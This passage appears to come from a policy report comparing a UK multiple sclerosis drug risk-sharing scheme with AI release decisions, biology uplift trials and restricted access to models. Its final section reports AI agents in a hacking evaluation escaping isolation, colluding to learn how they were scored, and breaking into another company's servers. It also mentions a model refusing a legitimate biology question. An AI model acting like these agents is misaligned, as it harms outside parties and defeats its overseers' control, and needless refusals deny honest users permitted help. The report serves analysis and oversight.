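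Much of the problem came from the Ontario records, which had been smoothed after the fact so that no patient's disability ever appeared to improve. Real scores can improve as well as worsen. In the scheme's early data, Pickin and colleagues counted 913 patients whose scores had improved on average and 1,195 whose scores had worsened. Comparing such patients with records that had every improvement removed was unfair and tended to hide any benefit from the drugs.

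The scheme's scientific advisers replaced the Ontario data with a database from British Columbia, which held the original scores of about 900 comparable patients from 1980 to 1995. They also added a second statistical method, a multilevel model, which estimates the average course of the disease and how far individual patients differ from it. The table gives the results for patients who began treatment in the relapsing-remitting stage, when symptoms flare up and then subside. The percentages show how much more slowly their disability worsened than each model predicted it would without treatment.

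| Follow-up | Untreated group | Markov model | Multilevel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Ontario | Worse than untreated | Not used |
| 6 years | British Columbia | 24% slower | 40% slower |
| 10 years | British Columbia | 14% slower | 31% slower |

The final analysis covered 4,862 patients, including some at a later stage of the disease. Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*, also reran the multilevel analysis using only the first two years of follow-up. Relapsing-remitting patients worsened 58% more slowly than predicted. The first analysis, which covered the same stage of the disease and length of follow-up, had found the drugs worse than no treatment.

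Even with the better records, the estimated benefit depended heavily on the choice of model. Over ten years the whole group worsened by an average of 1.53 points, and both models used that figure. The Markov model predicted that untreated patients would have worsened by 1.65 points, which implies that the drugs slowed the disease by 7%. The multilevel model predicted 2.13 points, which implies they slowed it by 28%. Patients who already needed a stick when they started worsened more than twice as fast as one model predicted and 37% more slowly than the other predicted.

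Part of the gap came from the Markov model's assumption that the chance of moving from one score to another stays the same over time. When Palace and colleagues let those chances differ between the first two years and later ones, the Markov estimate rose from 7% to 24%. Both models estimated that quality of life, on which the price depended, declined 23% to 24% more slowly with treatment than without it. A third model estimated that treatment delayed the need for a walking stick by about four years.

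There is decent evidence that the drugs slowed disability. The scheme's estimate of the effect after two years, 0.22 points, was close to the 0.25 points found by combining randomised trials, and the models built from the British Columbia records accurately reproduced the course of the disease in untreated patients in Wales. A comparison with patients from the 1980s could still overstate the drugs' benefit if multiple sclerosis has become milder since. Pickin and colleagues thought this possible, but Palace and colleagues found no sign of it in British Columbia or Wales.

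The size of the effect is less certain, and it shrank over time. In the multilevel model, the reduction in worsening for the whole group fell from 53% after two years to 28% after ten. At six years, quality of life among the relapsing-remitting patients was declining about 42% more slowly than predicted, above the 38% needed for the drugs to be cost-effective. At ten years, it was declining 24% or 31% more slowly, depending on the model. Palace and colleagues warned that the benefit might not justify the drugs' prices in some health systems, particularly where they cost more.

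### The case against the scheme, and for it

Before the scheme had produced any results, Sudlow and Counsell (2003) argued in *Problems with UK government's risk sharing scheme for assessing drugs* that the government should spend the money on independent research instead. Claxton and Palmer's later framework partly supports them, because under it approval with research suits a poor-value treatment only if the study cannot be done any other way. A long randomised trial would have been difficult, but nobody showed that it was impossible. It became almost impossible once the NHS had promised the drugs to every eligible patient.

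After the two-year results, the criticism grew much harsher. Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme ‘a costly failure’* reported that researchers had argued in the BMJ that the NHS could have saved about £250 million by completing an assessment two years after the scheme began. This figure seems too high. It equals the scheme's entire estimated cost over five years, so saving that much would have required the NHS to stop buying the drugs altogether, whereas the scheme provided only for lower prices. The delay was a failure, but an assessment completed on time would have relied on the Ontario records and would probably have been wrong.

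The scheme also distorted later decisions. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* reported the argument of James Raftery, a health economist, that NICE was judging newer multiple sclerosis drugs against the scheme's four drugs, which NICE itself had found to be poor value. NICE later confirmed that its appraisals had generally made that comparison. They had assumed that the scheme made the older drugs cost-effective, which nobody had yet checked. A new drug could therefore look like good value merely because it was a modest improvement on an expensive one.

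The critics also objected to who ran the scheme. All the participating manufacturers had seats on its steering committee, alongside the health departments, patients' charities and professional bodies. The four companies and the government split the administrative costs equally, and an official who had helped negotiate the scheme co-wrote both the two-year and ten-year papers. Pickin and Cooper's team, based mainly at the University of Sheffield, ran the monitoring at first. It decided not to apply when the contract came up again because it was unhappy with the proposed terms on data access and publication rights, and a commercial research company took over. As a partial safeguard, independent scientists planned the final analysis, and the companies could attend their meetings only as observers.

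Defenders of the scheme pointed first to access. The Department of Health's *Equality Impact Screening Assessment Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme* reported about 12,000 people on treatment, more than 70 specialist centres and over 200 specialist nurses, many in posts that the scheme had helped pay for. The MS Society, a patients' charity, was also angry, but its chief executive, quoted in Hospital Pharmacy Europe, blamed the way the scheme had been run, not the drugs.

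NICE's later reappraisal of the drugs provides a better defence of the scheme. NICE preferred the scheme's data to the trials because the follow-up was longer and the patients were those the NHS treats. It accepted a pooled estimate that the drugs slowed progression by about a fifth, and assumed that this effect would halve after ten years. It could then distinguish between the drugs by price, rejecting Betaferon, the most expensive, and recommending Extavia, the same substance under another brand name. FDAnews' *NICE Approves Three MS Drugs After Price Reductions* (2018) reported that NICE approved Avonex, Copaxone and Rebif in draft guidance only after their prices fell.

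So the evidence did affect a decision, sixteen years after the scheme began. Companies cut their prices in 2002, when NICE was refusing the drugs, and again in 2018, when it could refuse them once more. The scheme's discounts were confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge what the reviews in between achieved.

### Could monitoring of an AI model do better?

The scheme's designers did at least identify the uncertainty they wanted to resolve, which was whether the drugs' early effect on disability would last. They chose one measure of that effect and specified, before they had any data, how large a shortfall would lower the price. An AI developer that runs a model on its own service could similarly state, for example, what share of attempts to get dangerous help may succeed before it restricts access. A promise to "monitor for misuse" would not be equivalent, because no result would require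 the developer to act.

A disability score could also be converted into QALYs because its relation to quality of life was known, whereas a count of successful attempts to misuse a model has no known relation to harm. Most people who get past a model's safeguards may be curious or testing it, and the developer usually cannot see what they do next. The developer's monitoring could therefore show whether the safeguards work as promised without showing whether the release is doing more good than harm.

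A developer can set up a comparison group more easily than the NHS could. It can release a new model to randomly chosen customers first and keep the others on the old one for a few weeks, which few people would consider unethical. Comparing the two groups would give better evidence on errors, or on how often customers attempt misuse, than the multiple sclerosis scheme had. Because both groups can also use other companies' models, the comparison would measure only what the new model adds to those, but that is the right quantity for a decision about that one model.

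The advantage disappears when the harm falls on people outside both customer groups, such as fraud victims. An analyst would then have to compare the amount of fraud before and after the release. This historical comparison can go wrong, as the Ontario one did, because police may change how they record fraud or criminals may switch to a different model in the same month. To guard against such errors, the analyst should choose the baseline before release, inspect the original records, and test the method on a period when the answer is known. The developer should also compare each model with a fixed reference point. If it judges each model only against the previous one, a mistake about the first will carry through to all later models, as happened with the newer multiple sclerosis drugs.

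Getting the evidence on time is harder. The scheme's first review was due around the end of 2005, two years after recruitment was planned to end, but the results came out four years late. Meanwhile the NHS kept paying for the drugs. Towse and Fenwick (2022) argue that schemes like this have costs of their own, and that allocating those costs efficiently gives the parties the right incentive to reduce uncertainty. The companies in this scheme paid a share of the administrative costs, but the delay didn't reduce their sales. A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence, such as an automatic price cut or, for an AI model, an automatic reduction in access.

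A developer that replaces its models within months needs answers in weeks. It can get them from its own records for common problems, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a model would cause a disaster once in ten years on average. The chance of a year of monitoring passing without one would be about 90%, compared with 99% if the model were ten times safer. A year without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the model is the safer kind, and extending the deadline by a few months would not help much.

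An independent body could judge the evidence on AI, but it would need the original records and the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's consent, not just a seat at meetings. The Sheffield team declined to continue over these two matters. The developer holds the records of how people use its model and earns money from the release, so it has both the means and the motive to present the results in a good light. Customers' privacy is a fair objection to publishing the records, but a much weaker one to letting a vetted body read them in confidence.

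The last requirement is the power to change the terms. The NHS had limited its own power to do so. A Department of Health reminder shows that it was still under a legal direction to fund the drugs during the monitoring, so it could seek a lower price but could not stop buying. A developer running its own service has far more control, because it can tighten a safeguard or withdraw a model within hours, though it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. But the developer would lose revenue by using this power, so either someone else must be able to compel it to act, or it must commit in advance to a rule that outsiders can check.

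The scheme's main remedy, a lower price, has no good equivalent in AI. When a drug works less well than expected, a price cut compensates the health system, which can spend the savings on other patients. A cheaper AI subscription doesn't help the victim of a fraud committed with the model, and it might increase the harm by attracting more users. The terms that matter for an AI model are who may use it, for what purposes, and with which safeguards.

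## Trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with safeguards, without knowing whether they were necessary. Its tests had not settled whether the model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which are meant to make the model harder to misuse and to prevent theft of its weights.

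Part of the evidence for this decision came from an experiment with a control group. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such an experiment for only one of seven developers, Anthropic itself. There were therefore almost no randomised trials of AI risk in mid-2025. That summer, however, researchers put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks to measure how much AI helped them.

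### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic's policy bases safeguards on what a model can do. The third of its AI Safety Levels applies once a model can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also applies if Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below that threshold, so uncertainty favours the safeguards. Claxton's argument against significance tests also applies to this rule, because the rule sets a burden of proof without taking account of what the safeguards cost. But comparing expected costs and benefits can lead to the same decision if the possible loss is large enough.

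Anthropic describes the trial in the model's system card, which reports its pre-release tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet access, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for a group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors.

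Anthropic had decided that an uplift (the ratio of the two groups' scores) of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, but Anthropic judged this too close to 2.8 to rule out danger.

That was the right decision with so few participants. The system card gives the Opus 4 and control scores as plus or minus 13 points without defining the range. If 13 points is the spread among individuals, the true ratio could be from about 1.7 to 3.7, and if it is a margin of error, the range is wider. The trial also could not have reached the fivefold threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" but does not say that it assigned participants to the groups at random.

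The decision also drew on the views of Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages, though it still made errors that would have defeated many attempts. Written tests of biological knowledge could no longer provide much reassurance because, as the research group Epoch AI shows, models had quickly come to outscore human experts on most of the public ones.

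Being able to write a plan also doesn't mean being able to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. The company saw no sign that its model helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the pilot gave little evidence either way. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI developers.

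### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the larger study from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on harmless tasks that stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus.

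The design was good by the standards of medical trials. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the work did not know which participants had used AI. Participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

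The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, a core task, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI got further through nearly every task, even where they did not finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this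 a positive trend.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices got less out of them than they could have. The study was only partly randomised. Ten people alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 others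 worked under one condition only.

Anthropic ran two more written trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, this time with trained biologists. In the first, participants using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results. Participants using Opus 4.5, an older model, had averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor, which suggests that a difference of one error may be noise. In the second trial, the graders found no plan that was likely to succeed and had also benefited a lot from the model's help.

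### From a laboratory task to expected harm

Researchers do not agree on what uplift means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a definition from the research institute RAND, which covers any improvement in human performance, with one from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which concerns bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. A trial can measure uplift in RAND's sense, but a regulator deciding about a release needs to know how much the release would change expected harm, which neither definition covers.

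That change depends on several quantities. In simplified form,

$$\Delta H = A \times (s_1 - s_0) \times r \times (1 - d) \times L$$

where $A$ is the number of people a year who would seriously try to cause an outbreak, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are their chances of getting through the laboratory work with and without the model, $r$ is the chance that they would manage everything else, $d$ is the chance that existing defences would stop them, and $L$ is the loss if they succeeded. The Active Site trial provides an estimate of $s_1 - s_0$ and of nothing else in the formula.

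Even that estimate comes from people unlike those a regulator would worry about. Active Site paid its recruits by the hour, forbade them to study at home, and had no reason to think any of them wanted to hurt anyone. Someone who did might be more persistent or have colleagues who knew the work. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so the 6.6% success rate without AI is a poor guide to what a lone novice would achieve. That baseline matters because it determines how much a given ratio adds to the chance of success. Tripling a chance of one in a million adds two in a million, while tripling a chance of one in ten adds twenty percentage points.

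The other terms may not stay fixed either. A model that makes an attack look feasible could increase $A$ by leading people to try who otherwise would not have, and it could help with the later steps in $r$. Existing defences include checks by companies that make DNA to order. A government that improves these checks lowers the harm from every model, including models that no regulator controls.

Medicine has long faced this kind of gap with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about because they can observe them sooner. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with a higher risk of death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, patients who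 took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo. The multiple sclerosis drugs raised a milder version of this doubt, since a fall in relapses did not prove that they would slow lasting disability.

Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes because many trials have measured both, and treatments that lowered one have generally lowered the other. Nobody can validate an uplift trial this way, because there is no series of AI-assisted outbreaks to compare it with. Researchers can at least check one surrogate against another, such as scores on computer-based tasks against success in the laboratory. Novices with AI did about four times as well on the computer-based tasks, but in the laboratory they completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but a developer who had predicted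 laboratory success from the computer scores would have greatly overestimated it.

The only evidence on the last step, from the laboratory to an outbreak, is opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, falling to 0.2% once the forecasters learned the trial's result. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median was 0.7%.

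An appraiser could put these figures into a value-of-information model, as Claxton and Neumann's team did with thirteen clinicians' guesses about donepezil. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the difference between 0.3% and 0.7% amounts to $4 billion in expected damage in that year alone. But the middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The forecasts also cover the risk from all developers' models together. A regulator deciding about one release needs to know how much risk that release adds, which nobody asked the forecasters to estimate.

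### Two readings of the null result

There is a fairly strong case that the Active Site trial is reassuring. Conditions favoured the novices, who had a laboratory, materials and unfiltered models, yet about 95% of those with AI failed. The median forecaster had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. The confidence interval for the main outcome lies entirely below 2.8, the highest ratio at which Anthropic had considered the risk acceptable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. One of its researchers helped to run the trial.

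On the other hand, the trial was too small for tasks as hard as these turned out to be. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they had expected, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The table shows how far a null result should move someone who began by thinking an effect and no effect equally likely. It uses Hong and colleagues' figures for the trial's power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm.

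| Effect of AI on the success rate | Chance of detecting it | Probability of the effect after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| From 6.6% to about 12% | 36% | 40% |
| From 6.6% to about 17% | 73% | 22% |
| From 18.8% to 40.4%, as planned | 90% | 10% |

So a null result is little evidence against a doubling. The calculation uses only the fact that the difference was not significant. One fewer person succeeded in the AI group, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect, but still weak because the difference is so small.

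The trial may also be too old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing one planning step of a core task, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. Only 12 of them finished the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that just 29 had planned correctly by their last attempt. If only those 29 had any chance of finishing, the success rate in the hands-on part was 41%, about twice as high as it had seemed, and bad advice from the models explained more of the failure.

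This changes how long the null result should last. A better model would remove the earlier model's mistakes, but novices would still be held back by lacking practical skills that they can gain only at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift, but they did not run one. Before this reanalysis, the forecasters in Parry and Williams's survey expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of just 7% with AI.

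The trial is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026. It was not designed to test whether AI helps experts, who are already much closer to being dangerous. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

### The value of a result that expires

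The value of the Active Site trial depends on how long people will go on using a model after the results come out, much as a drug trial's value depends on how many patients are still to be treated. A drug is still the same molecule ten years after its trial, but four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, including Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to the model whose release had prompted Anthropic's safeguards. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about eight months after the first session.

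Suppose strict safeguards cost a model's users £10 million a month in useful work that the model refuses to do. Without them, the model causes an average of £30 million of harm a month if it gives novices serious help and none if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Dropping the safeguards would cost an expected £15 million a month, so the developer keeps them. A perfect study would let the developer drop them in the harmless case, which saves an average of £5 million for each month the model stays in use after the study. If the study takes eight months and the model is in use for twelve, the study is worth £20 million, far more than the $1.9 million the Active Site trial cost. If a new model replaces this one after six months, the study is worth nothing unless its result also applies to the new model.

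A result about an old model often won't apply to a new one well enough to change the decision. In this example, the developer should drop the safeguards only if the probability that the new model gives serious help is below a third. A reassuring result about the old model might leave that probability at 40%. The developer would have learned something but would still keep the safeguards, so the study would have had no value for that decision.

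An alarming result stays useful for longer than a reassuring one, because a more capable successor will probably help novices at least as much. But a developer that already has strict safeguards would keep them after an alarming result, so only a reassuring result, which goes out of date sooner, could change its decision. A developer without safeguards would change its decision only after an alarming result. If it puts the probability of serious help at 20%, it expects £6 million of harm a month, which is less than the £10 million that safeguards would cost. A perfect study would then be worth £4 million a month on average, all of it from alarming results that would remain useful for later models. By this reasoning, the developers with the most to learn from uplift trials in 2025 were those that had neither trials nor strong safeguards.

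METR's post proposes running large trials about every six months, independently of any one release, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on each model. This should make the trials better value for money, because setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, but adding another model to an existing trial costs little. There would still be a gap between trials, and METR accepts that the proposal works only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release.

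Evidence about safeguards also goes out of date, even when the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests using 542 biology questions, some dangerous and some harmless. In early November 2026, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A regulator who relied on tests from the day of release would have had the wrong figure for how often the safeguards block harmless questions.

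### Do precautionary safeguards amount to approval with research?

When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be less capable than feared. Together with the money for the laboratory trial, this looks a lot like approval with research, because the public could use the model while Anthropic collected evidence and kept the power to change the terms.

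Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4 with safeguards for general use and confined the version without safeguards to research, where the novices in the laboratory could use it. This avoids the problem with the angina treatment, where approval would probably have prevented the trial. Researchers could still study the unrestricted version after the release, because people in a control group could not get it at home. Capable open-weight models weaken this advantage, since anyone can run them without a developer's filters.

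The waiting burdens legitimate biologists. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how two researchers asked several models a question about a method for clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight models answered, and two of the open-weight models gave better answers than Opus 5. The test had only one question, and one person marked the answers, so it cannot show how often such refusals happen. It does suggest that on some subjects the safeguards inconvenience honest users, while a dishonest user could switch to another model.

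METR argues that a developer needs months to build good filters and should have them working before a trial shows that they are necessary. Using them early also lets the developer learn from customers' complaints and reduce mistaken refusals. This benefit would count in the drug framework too, since doctors get better at a new procedure with practice.

Anthropic's arrangement lacked a rule fixed in advance, like the one for price cuts in the multiple sclerosis scheme. Anthropic didn't specify what result would lead it to lift the safeguards or when it would decide, and it judged its own evidence. By September 2026, users of Claude Opus 5.5 saw a notice that the model was more capable and therefore had stronger safeguards. That may well have been sensible, but it means that the safeguards were based on each new model's capabilities rather than on the findings of the trial Anthropic had helped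 to fund.

A rule for lifting safeguards would have taken effect too late to be of much use. Suppose Anthropic had promised in May 2025 to lift the extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if a laboratory trial ruled out an uplift of more than 2.8. The Active Site trial would have met that condition nine months after the model's release, based on four successes in one group and five in the other. Anthropic could then have removed the safeguards, but it had already replaced the model in August 2025.

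## Restricted release of AI models, and tests that caused harm

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence. The nearest option in drug appraisal is to recommend a treatment "only in research". Developers restrict their newest models even more tightly while testing them in-house, before any outsider can use them. In July 2026, during one of these tests at OpenAI, AI agents broke into another company's computers.

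### Who could use the Mythos models

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the original terms. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs. It would test those safeguards on a less risky model.

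By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking or sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Selected partners got another new model, Mythos 5.

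Three days after the release, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government cited national security and that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with officials.

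By November 2026, Anthropic was offering two versions of one underlying model at the same price. Any paying customer could use Fable 5.2, but when its safeguards flagged a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model usually answered instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Security teams and life scientists could apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2, and had to pass a check to use it (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). By default, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to monitor both versions for misuse.

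### What the restriction achieved

When NICE limits a drug to research, it wants a study to answer a particular question. In April, Anthropic said that the purpose of its restriction was to secure important software and that wider release would require better safeguards. It did not say what test the safeguards had to pass or when it would decide. Its November product pages list no finding that would lead Anthropic to widen or end access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also released Fable 5 almost a month before its own 90-day report was due, so it had not made that report a condition of release.

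The evidence from the partners was mostly about benefits. A count of the flaws they found does not show how many they fixed, let alone how many attacks this prevented. The partners' evidence also includes almost no information about misuse, because Anthropic had chosen them as people unlikely to misuse the model. Similarly, a drug company would learn little about a side effect from a trial that enrolled only patients who could not suffer it. Fable's much larger group of users provides better evidence on misuse. Anthropic has used experience with Fable to change the terms at least once, when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to block far fewer harmless questions.

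Restricted access can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose a model gives its users £25 million a month of benefit, but a general release would let attackers do £40 million a month of damage through flaws that defenders have not fixed. If defenders get the model first, they can reduce that damage to £10 million a month after three months. Immediate general release produces a net loss of £15 million a month for three months and, if defenders fix the flaws just as quickly, a net benefit of £15 million a month for the next nine, a total of £90 million over the year. Giving only defenders access for the first three months avoids the early losses, so the total is £135 million. Waiting is therefore worth £45 million, even though EVPI is zero because nothing in the example is uncertain.

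This is like a drug appraiser waiting for a price cut. The wait is valuable because it reduces the downside of adoption, and a regulator should judge it by how quickly defenders fix the flaws. Defenders gain nothing from further delay once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic expected in April that such capabilities would soon spread.

By November, Anthropic's arrangement was closer to what NICE calls an "optimised" recommendation, which covers only some of the eligible patients. Security teams and biologists get the version with fewer restrictions because they have more use for it and Anthropic has checked who they are. This arrangement could continue indefinitely without any study. Any difference between the two versions' scores comes from the safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On one set of scientific research tasks,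 Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a very small reduction. The reduction would presumably be larger for work in virology or network security.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, through which security teams can apply to use its models for defence. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reports. The companies differed more in how quickly they let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test their models. ENISA waited five months for Anthropic's restricted model but about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This was partly because OpenAI released Astra in September, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos 5. But keeping out a body equipped to study a restricted model delays the evidence that could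 justify lifting the restriction.

Restricting access also has a downside for defenders, because a vetting scheme will always leave out some who turn out to need the model. OpenAI brought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, into its programme only after OpenAI's own agents had attacked the company. Earlier access might not have prevented the attack.

### A test that broke into another company

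Developers often reduce a model's safeguards during testing to find out the most it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models this way on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It ran many agents, each a copy of a model working on a task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some agents with tasks like these escaped their isolated environments and looked for ways to cheat.

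OpenAI invited two staff from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not built in that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

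The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. They also used customer accounts at four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring alerted its staff three days later, and they traced the attack to their own test the next day.

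The agent counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so the evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

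OpenAI could probably have stopped the test earlier. One of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, and The Next Web reports that staff responding to another alert on 27 June decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI suspended some training of new models, at what it calls significant cost, and began to require monitoring of its more capable models during tests in which they can use tools.

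Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times, and agents took actions it had not authorised in ten of those runs. Some of this activity targeted real people and organisations, according to a report carried by Euronext.

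Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. This rate comes from one scenario, and many of the actions may have done no damage, so it is not an estimate of how often tests harm outsiders. It suggests, however, that an appraiser should not set that risk at zero.

### Adding harm during research to the value of waiting

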